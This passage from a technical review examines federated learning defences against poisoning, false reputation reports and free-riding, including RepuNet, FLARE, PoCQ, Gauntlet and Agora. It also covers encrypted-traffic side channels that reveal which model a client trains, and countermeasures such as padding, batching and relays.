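A node with little experience of a neighbour can learn about it from other nodes' reports, but the reports may be false. Malicious nodes can bad-mouth honest peers. They can also work together to raise one another's reputations, which *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls collusive boosting.

A malicious node can run RepuNet's reputation module and send false scores. Restricting reports to nodes with an active module therefore does not ensure that the reports are trustworthy, contrary to what Marroqui Penalva and colleagues argue.

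Suppose that six nodes in a fully connected federation of ten are malicious, the highest share in RepuNet's tests. An honest node gives one of them a score of 0.43. The three other honest nodes also report 0.43 and the five other malicious nodes report 1, so the mean of the reports is 0.79. If the node gives equal weight to its own score and the reports, the final reputation is 0.61 and it accepts the poisoner's model.

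Bad-mouthing works in the same way. If five of the ten nodes are malicious and all report 0 for an honest neighbour that deserves 0.85, the neighbour's final reputation is 0.58, below the threshold. Fewer liars can do this in a sparse network. If a node receives only two reports and both are 0, the same neighbour ends up with 0.43.

False reports about latency are particularly hard to check. If node A reports that B's model arrived 40 seconds late, the report may be false, or the link between A and B may be slow. Node C cannot determine which from its own link to B. RepuNet makes this harder because nodes exchange only a single combined reputation score, so C cannot distinguish a complaint about B's traffic from one about its model. The score A sends may also include reports from other nodes, so one false report can spread through several nodes. It would be safer for each node to use latency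 only for its own decisions and to share evidence about updates separately.

#### Looking for reports that stand out

Some systems check for nodes whose reputations differ from the rest. In *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning* (von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues, 2024), ten nodes scored one another based on how similar their models were and recorded the scores on a blockchain. The system averaged the scores each node received, then sharply reduced any average far from the median.

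When malicious nodes began submitting random opinions in round five, their reputations fell to zero. This result is encouraging but hard to explain, because the published algorithm scores a node by the opinions it receives, not those it gives. Random opinions are also easier to notice than coordinated negative opinions about one honest node.

A high score from a neighbour may mean only that the two models are wrong in the same way, so attackers can end up supporting one another without planning to. In another experiment, von der Assen and colleagues had four of the ten nodes poison their models. The poisoned models resembled one another, and the malicious nodes rated one another higher than the honest nodes rated each other. One honest node's model also became similar enough to the poisoned ones that both groups gave it middling ratings.

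Jia and colleagues instead use a statistical test to find pairs of nodes with correlated votes, and reduce the reputation of both. But honest nodes should often agree when they assess the same update. In the cloud experiment, pairs of evaluators agreed 82% of the time, which they convert to a correlation of about 0.22. At their significance level of 1%, the test would typically flag a correlation of that size after about 140 shared votes. The system rarely pairs the same nodes repeatedly, which should delay penalties for honest pairs but may also delay the discovery of real collusion.

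*FLAI Protocol* tries to limit collusion by capping how many peers a client can evaluate and periodically changing which peers each client evaluates. Colluding clients then have fewer chances to rate each other.

#### Making peers show their evidence

*PoCQ* makes many false reports provable. Each node first publishes a hash of its update and the size of the change in each layer. It then sends the update to four to six assigned validators. Each validator compares the sizes with those of the other updates it holds, and rejects the update if the sizes for at least two of the model's four layers are far outside the normal range. It also checks whether the update points in the opposite direction from the others.

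The validator must publish the numbers behind its vote. Anyone can recalculate the size test from public information, so a validator that rejects a normal update because of its size contradicts the record and is permanently removed. Checking the direction test requires the updates themselves, which the validator must disclose if the rejected node challenges the vote.

An unusual update can come from unusual data, so PoCQ suspends the node only temporarily, for five rounds at first and twice as long each time after that. In simulations of five attacks on a 20-node network with uneven medical-image data, PoCQ suspended 8 of 20 attackers and 4 of 80 honest nodes, counting each node once per attack. An older system in which validators retrain each update caught 12 attackers but also excluded 25 honest nodes. PoCQ still depends on an honest majority. When 10 of the 20 nodes reversed their updates,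 accuracy fell to 13%.

Peers can also check some claims about communication. In Li and colleagues' system, two conflicting signed messages prove equivocation to everyone. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) addresses false reports about which devices are in contact. If B has just delivered a message to A but leaves A off its list of neighbours, A knows that the list is wrong. A looks for agreement among several witnesses about links it cannot observe.

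The system keeps this trust in reports separate from its estimate of each link's reliability, so it can still trust reports from a device with a poor connection. In tests with 100 mobile clients, honest devices gave no weight to malicious models even when 80% of the clients were malicious. But these attackers left every honest device off their lists, so they failed the check in every round. An attacker that reported its own links correctly and misreported only distant ones would be harder to detect.

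Herath and colleagues' scheme avoids false reports because each client scores peers using only its own interactions with them. But a client has no information about a new peer until the two have exchanged models, and every client has to detect a malicious peer for itself.

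## How does a central server add timing and participation to its checks on updates?

A central server can measure every client's timing itself, so it does not depend on reports from peers, which may be false. The FLARE reputation system, by Younesi and colleagues, gives each client two scores based on its updates and one based on its timing and participation. It combines the three scores to decide how much the client's update should count.

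### Three scores for each client

The consistency score compares a client's update with a moving average of its own earlier updates. If $\Delta_i^t$ is the update from client $i$ in round $t$ and $\bar\Delta_i^{t-1}$ is that average, the score is

$$r_1^t = 0.7\,r_1^{t-1} + 0.3\cos\left(\Delta_i^t,\, \bar\Delta_i^{t-1}\right)$$

A client loses points when its updates suddenly change direction, but one that has flipped its labels since the first round may avoid this penalty because its updates can be consistent with one another.

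The server computes the anomaly score by comparing the update with the others in the same round. It measures how far each parameter lies from the round's mean, relative to how much that parameter varies between clients, and combines the results into a single distance $d$. The score is 1 if $d$ is at most 2.5 and $e^{-0.5(d-2.5)}$ above that, so a distance of 4.5 scores 0.37.

The temporal score does not use the update at all:

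$$r_3 = 0.7\,p + \frac{0.3}{1+v}$$

Here $p$ is the client's participation rate over recent rounds and $v$ is the variance of its response times. Younesi and colleagues intend the temporal score to penalise clients that rarely take part and clients with erratic timing, which may be attacking intermittently. Clients in this system also add random noise to their updates for privacy, which makes the first two scores less precise but does not affect the temporal score.

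### Soft exclusion

The server computes a reputation $R$ as a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights that change from round to round. A score gets more weight if it varies widely between clients and separates those with a poor record from the rest. The server also adjusts the weights for the stage of training and the kind of attack it suspects. For example, it doubles the importance of the temporal score if it suspects that attackers are alternating between good and bad behaviour.

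These adjustments may have little effect. Suppose 20% of clients are attackers with anomaly scores of 0.2, and honest clients score 0.9. The variance is then 0.078 and the gap is 0.7. If the server multiplies the two, as the description implies, the result is 0.055. Even after the largest increases for early training and a suspected scaling attack, the formula raises the anomaly score's weight only from 33% to about 37%. In RepuNet's published trace, by contrast, the two model metrics rose to 82% of the total weight.

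The server compares each reputation with a threshold:

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4\,c - 0.5\,a$$

where $c$ measures how far the model has converged and $a$ is the share of clients that look suspicious. The threshold rises as training settles down, when honest updates should be more consistent. It falls when many clients look suspicious, so that the server does not exclude too many of them during an attack.

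Clients whose reputation $R$ is at or above $\Theta$ get full weight. Those with a reputation between $\Theta/2$ and $\Theta$ get a weight of $R/\Theta$, and the server ignores those below $\Theta/2$. Younesi and colleagues call this soft exclusion. If $c$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.2, the threshold $\Theta$ is 0.6, so a client with a reputation of 0.45 has 75% of its normal influence. The published algorithm differs slightly, because it multiplies every accepted update by $R$ itself.

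Soft exclusion helps honest clients with unusual data, but good timing can also keep a poisoner in the federation. With equal weights, a perfect temporal score adds 0.33 to the reputation, which is above the example's exclusion line of 0.30. The server therefore cannot exclude a poisoner with perfect timing unless its consistency score is negative. Such a poisoner would still have 56% of its normal influence if it scored zero on both update tests.

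An excluded client may have no way to recover its reputation, although the system is meant to allow recovery. After each round, the algorithm adds 0.05 to the reputation of clients above the exclusion line and subtracts 0.15 from those below it, including clients that did not take part. In the experiments, the server chose only among clients that met its reputation threshold. An honest client that fell to 0.25 after a bad round therefore could not send a better update, and its reputation would reach zero two rounds later.

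### Problems with the temporal score

The variance of a client's response times depends on the unit of time, which Younesi and colleagues do not specify. The table compares two clients that answer every invitation, one with a standard deviation of 2 seconds in its response times and the other with 10 seconds.

| Unit | Temporal score, steady client | Temporal score, erratic client |
|---|---|---|
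| Milliseconds | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Seconds | 0.760 | 0.703 |
| Minutes | 1.000 | 0.992 |

Changing the unit from seconds to minutes raises the steady client's score by 0.24, much more than the difference between the two clients. Dividing the standard deviation by the client's average response time would remove the problem, because the ratio has no unit.

The score also measures how consistent a client's response times are, not how fast it replies. A free-rider that replies after half a second in every round has almost no variance in its response times, so it scores better than an honest phone whose training time varies.

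As with missed rounds, the server should measure participation as the share of invitations a client answered. In the experiments, the server selected 10 of 100 clients in each round. If $p$ is instead the share of all rounds a client joined, a client that answered every invitation would average 0.1, and its temporal score could not exceed about 0.37.

### What the ablation shows

Younesi and colleagues ran 200 rounds of training on three image datasets and repeated each experiment five times. Each client was invited about 20 times on average. To measure how much each part of the system contributed, they removed one part at a time, which is called an ablation. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when malicious clients sent random noise as their updates. The last column shows the average loss the paper reports from removing each part.

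| Version | 5% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.2% | 88.6% | 85.1% | – |
| Without temporal score | 89.9% | 85.0% | 82.4% | 2.75 |
| Without consistency score | 88.0% | 83.2% | 80.8% | 4.16 |
| Without anomaly score | 86.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% | 5.57 |
| Without soft exclusion | 83.5% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 8.38 |
| Without privacy noise | 90.4% | 85.9% | 83.3% | 1.77 |

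The temporal score matters least of the three, and its small benefit is hard to explain. None of the attacks involved deliberately late replies or missed rounds. The clients were parallel processes, so differences in response time came from how they shared the hardware, not from real phones or networks. An attacker that sent noise without training would probably have replied quickly and regularly, which would have improved its score.

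Adding privacy noise to updates usually lowers accuracy, yet removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.77 points. Removing something harmful can therefore appear to reduce accuracy by almost two points, which is another reason to treat a loss of 2.75 points as weak evidence that the temporal score detects attackers.

The temporal score appeared more useful against attackers that behaved honestly 70% of the time than against label flipping. With 20% of clients malicious, removing the score lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 87.0% to 81.4% under the intermittent attack and from 87.5% to 85.4% under label flipping. This fits the aim of catching intermittent attackers, but the formula does not identify which rounds contain a bad update, so an intermittent attacker that always replies on time gets a perfect score.

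### An attack that imitates honest updates

*A Little Is Enough* (2019) introduced the ALIE attack, which makes small changes to many parameters. In the version that Younesi and colleagues tested, the attackers jointly estimate the mean and spread of honest updates, then send artificial updates shifted by 1.5 to 3 standard deviations in a harmful direction. If honest clients change a parameter by 0.010 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004, an attacker might change it by 0.004. Many honest clients would send a value that low for one parameter, but the attackers shift a large number of parameters at once, and every attacker shifts them the same way.

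The anomaly score is poorly suited to detecting ALIE. The formula as written adds up squared deviations over every parameter, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million. An honest update would have a distance of roughly 3,300, far above the threshold of 2.5, so every client would score zero. The software presumably averages over the parameters, which would make a typical honest distance about 1. But an ALIE update shifted by 1.5 standard deviations would then have a distance of about 1.5, still below the threshold, and receive the maximum score of 1. Attackers using ALIE also have no reason to reply late or miss rounds.

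The FLARE reputation system did badly against the ALIE attack on two of the three datasets. Its F1 score was 0.863 on MNIST, but only 0.293 on CIFAR-10 and 0.226 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Against the attack that Younesi and colleagues designed themselves, which blends honest and artificial updates, it scored 0.71 on CIFAR-10.

These F1 scores probably measure how well the trained model classifies images, although Younesi and colleagues describe them as measures of how well the system detects malicious clients. They report an F1 of 0.855 on CIFAR-10 with no attack, but a detector's F1 would be zero or undefined with no malicious clients to identify. Under ALIE, the reported accuracies of 86.3%, 29.3% and 22.6% have the same digits as the F1 scores. The paper also gives detection scores for plain averaging, which does not flag any clients.

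The CIFAR-10 score of 0.293 is poor whether it measures detection or classification. If it measures detection and 20% of clients are malicious, flagging every client would do better, with an F1 of 0.33. If it measures classification, the model labels fewer than a third of the images correctly. There is therefore little evidence that the system detects malicious clients accurately, and its false positive rate is unknown.

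### Treating a poor link as uncertainty

A server can record a client's poor connection without counting it as bad behaviour. Kang and colleagues do this with subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a client into belief $b$, distrust $d$ and uncertainty $u$. The three add up to 1. If the server has recorded $\alpha$ good interactions and $\beta$ bad ones, then

$$b = (1-u)\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad d = (1-u)\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

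and $u$ is the probability that a packet fails to arrive. The reputation is

$$T = b + \gamma u$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that sets how much credit the client gets for the uncertain part.

An honest client that loses 30% of its packets and has sent 20 good updates has a belief of 0.7, a distrust of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.3. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, its reputation is 0.85, compared with 1 on a perfect link.

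Suppose the FLARE reputation system scores the same client, and resending packets raises the standard deviation of the client's response times from 2 to 10 seconds and makes it miss 4 of 20 deadlines. If response times are measured in seconds and participation is counted per invitation, the client's temporal score falls from 0.76 to 0.56. If its consistency score is 0.8, its anomaly score is 1 and all three scores are weighted equally, its reputation falls from 0.85 to 0.79.

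Kang and colleagues' method therefore lowers the reputation more in this example. It also lets the server see why the reputation fell. If the distrust is 0, the client has no record of bad updates, whereas a reputation of 0.79 in the FLARE reputation system could also come from a client with good timing and suspicious updates. The server can't see the reason if it looks only at $T$, as Kang and colleagues do when they choose clients by comparing $T$ with a threshold.

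The uncertainty also raises the reputation of malicious clients. A client that has sent 20 bad updates has a reputation of 0 if it loses no packets, but 0.15 if it loses 30% of them. The effect is limited, because such a client would need to lose 90% of its packets to reach 0.45.

The share of updates that never arrive would be a better measure of how much information the server is missing than packet loss. TCP resends lost packets, so the server can receive a complete update over a link with 30% loss and examine it as closely as any other.

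Kang and colleagues use the time a client spends training as evidence against it, not the time its reply takes to arrive, so a slow network doesn't make a client look as if it trained too little. Each client reports its training time, and the server checks whether that is long enough for the amount of data the client has. Protected hardware on the client is supposed to prevent it from overstating the time.

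The simulation had ten clients training on handwritten digits, with packet loss of up to 40%. Two clients altered labels, and four had data for only some digits. Raising the reputation threshold improved accuracy, but the results do not show how often the system rejected honest clients because of packet loss. The simulation also treated the four clients with limited data as unreliable, so the method protects a client with unusual data less than one with a bad connection.

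A server can also leave timing out of reputation. *FLIFRA* (Anley, Genovese and colleagues) scores each client by how far its update is from the median update. Being slow doesn't lower a client's score as long as its update arrives, but in every round the client furthest from the median scores zero, even if all the clients are honest.

### Gauntlet

Several groups have trained language models over the internet with participants they did not choose. These participants contribute computing power and train on public data, whereas participants in ordinary federated learning train on their own private data. In both cases, the organisers receive updates from machines they do not control.

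*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that pays participants according to how much their updates help. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. A machine called a validator does the scoring, as a server would in federated learning. The team used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds, and anyone could join.

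The validator starts with quick checks on a large group of participants:

1. Did the participant upload an update during a short period at the end of the round?
2. Do the arrays of numbers have the right dimensions and data types?
3. Is the participant's copy of the model up to date?

Each participant uploads to its own cloud storage, which timestamps the file. The validator compares this timestamp with the blockchain's clock, so a participant cannot simply claim to have been on time. The validator ignores updates that arrive too early or too late.

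For the third check, the participant sends two parameter values from each array in its model. If it sends $N$ values in total, the validator computes

$$\text{sync score} = \frac{1}{\eta N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{participant}}\right|$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each round moves every parameter up or down by exactly $\eta$, so a participant that is one round behind scores 1. The validator fails anyone who scores above 3. This is only a rough measure of delay because movements in opposite directions cancel out. If each movement were random, a participant would be about 15 rounds behind before its expected score passed 3.

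These checks take little compute, but testing an update's effect on the model takes much more, so the validator tests only about five participants' updates per round. For each one, it measures how much the update reduces the model's loss on random data, then ranks the participants. It also checks whether the update helps more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, as an honest participant's update usually should. A copied update should show no such advantage on average, even if it arrives on time and comes from an up-to-date model.

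The results of this last comparison go into a running score, $\mu$, which the validator multiplies by the participant's ranking score. Only the 15 participants with the highest combined scores contribute to the next model, and they contribute equally. Failing any quick check multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75. Three failures in a row would reduce a $\mu$ of 0.8 to 0.34, which could drop a participant out of the top 15, but one late upload might not. If $\mu$ is negative, the penalty raises the score, because multiplying by 0.75 moves it closer to zero.

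The timing and synchronisation checks mostly save work. In a simulation, Lidin and colleagues paused one participant for three rounds, and its ranking soon fell because its updates no longer helped as much. The loss test can therefore find outdated participants without the sync score, but more slowly, because the validator tests few updates per round. The quick checks always include the current top 15 participants, so the validator can replace an outdated one before its next loss test.

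A poisoner that uploads on time from an up-to-date model passes all three quick checks. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour may go undetected, and that one very large update could do damage before the participant's score falls. They limit this damage by scaling all updates to the same size. A backdoor would be harder to catch, because it may barely change the loss on random data.

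The model performed about as well as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps, which shows that the whole system can work with open participation. However, Lidin and colleagues do not report how many participants were malicious or how many of them the quick checks caught.

### Larger runs in 2026

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). At least 70 participants contributed. Each was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 graphics processors, and trained for a fixed 20 minutes per round. Exchanging updates and preparing for the next round then took about 70 seconds. This version of Gauntlet ran the quick checks in parallel with the loss tests.

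An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of them. The 31% it left out were not necessarily malicious. The system accepted at most 20 updates per round and kept spare participants to replace any that dropped out, so about four would have been left out even if every update had been good. The other three or so may have been late, faulty, copied or less useful. Lidin and colleagues do not break down the reasons for exclusion, so a detection rate or false positive rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

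In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a training run that used timing mainly to deal with unreliable machines. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics cards, helped to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, so the average machine joined about twice.

Agora did much of its checking before a machine could take part. Contributors needed a 200 Mbit/s connection and a round-trip delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. An admission service also checked that each machine was running unmodified software, to keep out those that might poison the model. The service gave each accepted machine a temporary signed credential, which the operator could refuse to renew.

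Each machine trained one part of the model and periodically averaged some of its parameters with machines training the same part. If a contributor's data arrived too slowly, the operator's machines finished the averaging without it. A contributor that failed two of its last three averaging rounds shut itself down. Avraham and colleagues used this rule because, in tests on a smaller model, training suffered when participation in averaging fell below about 85% and recovered after they removed the failing machines.

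The rule can remove honest contributors. In tests with simulated connections at the required speed, up to 15% of averaging rounds were incomplete. If a contributor failed 15% of its rounds independently, it would have about a 6% chance of failing at least two of any three. A removed contributor could rejoin, but only after 400 training steps catching up with the current model and another 100 processing data without influencing the average, which would take about seven hours at the run's typical speed.

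The shutdown rule runs on the contributor's own machine, so it does not defend against an attacker who can modify the software. The operator's machines enforce the time limits on averaging, but a poisoner with a fast connection can meet those limits. Agora therefore depends on the admission check to keep modified software out, and uses punctuality to decide whether a machine is reliable enough to take part.

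## What does traffic monitoring reveal about honest participants?

Traffic records from a hospital's router can help an operator notice a flood of messages or an unexplained transfer, but an intruder on the router can use the same records to study the hospital, even if the hospital encrypts its updates. In simulations by Severi and colleagues, an attacker used such traffic to find the clients that mattered most for one class of examples. Later experiments on physical testbeds show that an eavesdropper can also work out what kind of model a client is training.

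### Recognising a model from Wi-Fi traffic

Shuvo and colleagues built the FLARE fingerprinting attack (December 2025) to distinguish convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which usually process images, from recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process sequences such as heart recordings. In their testbed, a laptop, a MacBook and a small Jetson Orin computer trained over Wi-Fi with a server wired to the access point. The observer recorded encrypted packets at the access point and separated each device's traffic by its hardware address.

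An eavesdropper may start listening at any moment, so the attack works on windows of 250 to 300 seconds and computes two sets of features from each. The flow-level features, such as the average number of packets per second and the spread of packet sizes in each direction, summarise the whole window. The packet-level features are the number of packets in each length range and the size and timing of the first and last packets.

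For each set, a classifier made of many decision trees estimates the probability that the client is training a CNN. Another classifier combines the two probabilities into a final decision. If the flow-level estimate is 0.9 and the packet-level estimate is 0.4, it may choose CNN, because it has learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each estimate. Separate classifiers do the same for RNNs.

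The table gives F1 scores for one version of the second classifier.

| Test | Flow-level only | Packet-level only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, known models | 0.971 | 0.876 | 0.992 |
| RNN, known models | 0.946 | 0.688 | 0.980 |
| CNN, unknown models included | 0.929 | 0.510 | 0.909 |
| RNN, unknown models included | 0.917 | 0.554 | 0.879 |

Combining flow-level and packet-level features helped when the attacker had trained on every model in the test. When the test included unknown models, flow-level features alone scored slightly higher than the best combination, which reached 0.914 with a simpler second classifier. Scores varied too much between runs for these small differences to mean much, but an eavesdropper does not need the packet-level detail.

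The experiment trained every RNN on sequence data, so the classifier may have partly recognised the task rather than the neural network. Either way, an eavesdropper learns whether the client holds images or sequences. The result is also more realistic than the earlier one in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025), which ran the server and clients on one machine. In that earlier test, the best classifier was right on all 23 test recordings, and the other two made one mistake each (95.7% accuracy).

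Anyone who takes part in the federation already has the model, so this leak helps only outsiders. An outsider can use it to slow training efficiently. Shuvo and colleagues cut the bandwidth of attacked clients by two thirds of what their type of model needed. Attacking one client in a synchronous system more than doubled the time to reach 90% accuracy when the attacker had correctly identified a CNN, but the delay was only 0.1% when the attacker mistook the CNN for an RNN and set the wrong limit.

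### Recognising a model from 5G signals

Although an outsider cannot see a client's packets on a 5G network, the base station broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that specify which device may send or receive, when, and how much. *FLINT* (July 2026) uses only these messages, which a software-defined radio can pick up without joining the network.

A device gets a new temporary identifier each time it reconnects, so the attacker first has to work out which identifiers belong to the same device. Two identifiers active at the same time must belong to different devices. If one identifier disappears and another appears within half a second, they probably belong to the same device. In a ten-minute recording of three devices and eight identifiers, this method linked every identifier correctly. Linking them would be much harder in a busy cell with hundreds of phones.

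The attack then examines how activity is spread over short and long timescales, how regular the training rounds are, and how the traffic changes between rounds. It distinguished CNNs, RNNs and transformers (the type of network behind large language models) with an average F1 of 0.930.

*FLINT* also tested simple statistics like those in the FLARE fingerprinting attack, adapted to what a 5G receiver can see. These scored 0.834, or 0.877 once the researchers filled in scheduling messages that the receiver had missed. The paper concludes that simple statistics are insufficient, because CNNs and transformers of similar size send similar amounts of data and differ mainly in the timing of their rounds. That conclusion is a little strong, because 0.877 is far above guessing among three model families. A log that contains only coarse statistics can still reveal which family a participant is training.

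The attack wrongly classified 89% of traffic that belonged to none of the three families, such as ordinary phone use, as coming from one of the known models. At that rate, if three of 100 devices in a cell were training, the attack would also label about 86 of the other 97 as training. An attacker would first need some other way to find the federated learning clients.

### Other leaks: demonstrated and suggested

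Message length can reveal facts about a person, not only about a model. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a leak in Google's platform, which processes phones' encrypted uploads inside trusted execution environments. Suppose the platform counts users by app and type of phone, and an insider has filled five groups with fake users, all on Android. In an early version of the software, the message to the next machine was 190 bytes if the one real user belonged to an existing group, such as Reddit on Android. If the user had Reddit on an iPhone, the software had to add a group and the message grew to 217 bytes. An insider watching the network could therefore learn which type of phone the user had. The example involves counting users, not training a model, and the insider needs to control all the other contributions.

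Two other demonstrated leaks do not depend on network traffic. *OLIVE* (2022) shows that someone who watches a server's memory can learn about a client's training data from the positions of the entries that Top-K compression keeps. Choosing the positions at random removes this leak. The second leak comes from FoolsGold, the defence that gives similar clients less weight, so an attacker who imitates a target has less influence when the target is present. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) used this to detect whether a target was taking part, and was correct in 85% of cases over ten runs. A strong attack that did not use the defence was 67.5% accurate.

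Inferences about people's habits are less well tested. In *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT*, Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues (2026) suggest that traffic from household devices could show which devices are active, when someone is at home and what their routine is. Phones in Google's system train only while idle and charging, so a month of training traffic could plausibly show roughly when the owner goes to bed, or that they were away for a week.

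Traffic timing may also reveal how much data a client holds. *MammothDP* (2026) points out that training takes longer with every extra record, so running time can undermine a guarantee meant to hide whether one record is present. Suppose a hospital in a federated learning system trains on 1,000 records in 25 seconds. If the silent interval between its download and upload later grows to 27.5 seconds, an observer might infer that it now has 1,100 records, though a busy machine could cause the same delay. This inference would be more reliable for tracking changes at one hospital than for comparing two phones, whose speeds may differ by a factor of five or more.

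### Why some leakage remains

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, prove that encrypted traffic must leak something if the system limits how much it distorts that traffic. Suppose two kinds of model differ by $\bar\Delta$ on some traffic statistic, and encryption, padding and the network together shift the traffic by at most $C$ on average. As long as $\bar\Delta > 2LC$, the information that an observer gains is at least

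$$I \ge \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{\rho\,(\bar\Delta - 2LC)}{2}\right)^2 \text{ bits}$$

Here $L$ measures how strongly the statistic responds to a change in the traffic, and $\rho$ is the share of the difference that remains at the observer's position. If the statistic runs from 0 to 1, $\bar\Delta$ is 0.5, $C$ is 0.1, and $L$ and $\rho$ are both 1, the bound is 0.016 bits. Telling two equally likely models apart takes 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees some leak but doesn't guarantee that it is large enough to use. A system can avoid this minimum leak only by distorting its traffic more, which takes extra bandwidth or time.

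### Padding a compressed update

Padding adds meaningless bytes so that every message has the same length. If a client pads the ResNet-18 update that Top-K compression reduces to 0.9 MB to a fixed 2 MB, it sends an extra 1.1 MB, or 122% more. At 20 Mbit/s, the upload takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.36. Over 200 rounds, the client sends 400 MB instead of 180 MB, which is still less than ten uncompressed updates.

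Neither a network observer nor a security monitor on the router can now use size to distinguish this model from any other whose updates fit into 2 MB. If a client mistakenly sends 16-bit values, its compressed update shrinks from 0.9 MB to 0.67 MB, but both versions are now padded to 2 MB. The server can still detect the mistake by decrypting the update, removing the padding and measuring what is left. Some large differences remain visible on the network. Under a threshold rule, the poisoned update that grew to 71 MB would fill 36 messages of 2 MB.

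Padding updates does not hide their timing. *FLINT* tested this defense by compressing updates where possible and padding them to 5 or 10 MB. The attack identified none of the CNNs at 5 MB but 85% of them at 10 MB, and it identified every RNN at both sizes. Across all the tests it was right 80% of the time, and the padding increased traffic by 14% to 89%. Retraining the classifier on padded traffic might make the attack more accurate, including on the 5 MB CNNs.

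Padding by a random amount can cost less than always padding to the largest size. Bell-Clark and colleagues draw the amount from a distribution designed for differential privacy, which limits how much one person's contribution can change the probability of any observation. The padded length is

$$\max(v,\; v + \tau + \eta), \qquad \eta \sim \text{Lap}(\Delta/\varepsilon)$$

where $v$ is the true length, $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change it, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. The random term $\eta$ can be negative, so the constant $\tau$ makes it very unlikely that the padding runs out. If $\Delta$ is 27 bytes, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the permitted failure probability $\delta$ is 0.0001, the average padding is about 265 bytes. That more than doubles a 190-byte message but would be negligible in a large one.

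Google has implemented this defence in its open-source library. It suits a message sent once, but a federated learning client sends updates every round, and an observer can average out the random padding if the true length stays the same. Under the simplest accounting, 20 rounds at $\varepsilon = 1$ give a total $\varepsilon$ of 20, which is very weak protection. Repetition does not weaken fixed padding in this way.

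### Fixed schedules and batches

A fixed schedule makes every client upload at a set time, however quickly it trained. This can hide differences in hardware and dataset size, but fast clients have to wait. If the phones that Hard and colleagues measured all uploaded 180 seconds after training started, the median phone would wait about two and a half minutes, and one phone in 20 would still miss the upload time.

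The server can no longer notice a reply that came too soon, so a free-rider with a ready-made fake update looks like any other client. It also loses its partial check on clients that exaggerate how many examples they trained on. Clients could report their true finishing time inside the encrypted message, but a malicious client would lie. The server can still see missed slots and floods of traffic.

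A schedule does not hide that a client is taking part unless the client also sends dummy messages when it is not training. These would hide participation from an attacker like the one Severi and colleagues studied, provided that downloads follow the same pattern. The server could still keep its participation records, because it could recognise the dummies after decryption, which a router could not do. A phone that uploads a 2 MB message every ten minutes sends 288 MB a day, most of it dummy data.

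Liu, Cheng and Liu cite a lower-overhead shaping method for web browsing that groups traffic into bursts and makes pairs of websites look alike, adding about 31% more bandwidth and 34% more delay. In *NetShaper*, Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) describe a system that lets an operator choose the trade-off between privacy, bandwidth and delay. They tested it on video streaming and a web service. Federated learning might tolerate more delay than either, because nobody is waiting for a page to load, but its updates are large, so shaping them would take a lot of extra bandwidth.

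Batching hides which client sent what by forwarding several updates together. David Chaum proposed this for anonymous messages in 1981. A gateway shared by five hospitals could hold their updates until all five arrive, then send them at once. Someone watching the connection to the server would see one large transfer and couldn't tell which hospital finished first. But every update has to wait for the slowest hospital, and a failure at the gateway stops all five. The server also no longer learns when each hospital's update arrived, though the gateway could log the times and release them during an investigation. An eavesdropper inside one hospital can still see that hospital's traffic.

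### Relays and anonymous credentials

A relay hides a client's address from the server. The relay's operator can still see the address, but if the client encrypts its update so that only the server can read it, the relay and server operators would have to share their records to link the update's contents to the address. The relay adds some delay, and it does not protect against someone monitoring the client's Wi-Fi.

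When clients connect through a relay, the server can no longer detect that 500 of them share an address, or that a hospital's credential has appeared in another country. It also cannot use TCP acknowledgements to time a client's training, because the relay sends them. The IETF draft standard *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* lists anonymising proxies among its security considerations, alongside Sybil attacks and client authentication. These topics are related because a server that gives up client addresses needs another way to limit fake clients.

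Hiding a client's network address does not keep the client anonymous if the server can read its individual updates. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise clients from their updates alone, using recordings of human movement as a stand-in for vehicle sensor data. The classifiers identified the sender almost perfectly. Anonymity from the server therefore also requires secure aggregation or some other way to conceal the updates.

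Anonymous credentials let a client prove that it belongs to the federation without showing which member it is. Permanent pseudonyms are weaker because an observer can link a fixed pseudonym to a pattern of traffic, as *AnoFel* (2023) notes. *FedPoP* (2025) lets a client later prove to a service provider that it helped to train a model. The clients jointly create a signature during training, and each can then prove that it holds the matching secret. The provider cannot link two proofs from the same client. The system added 0.97 seconds to training with secure aggregation, and each proof took 0.06 seconds.

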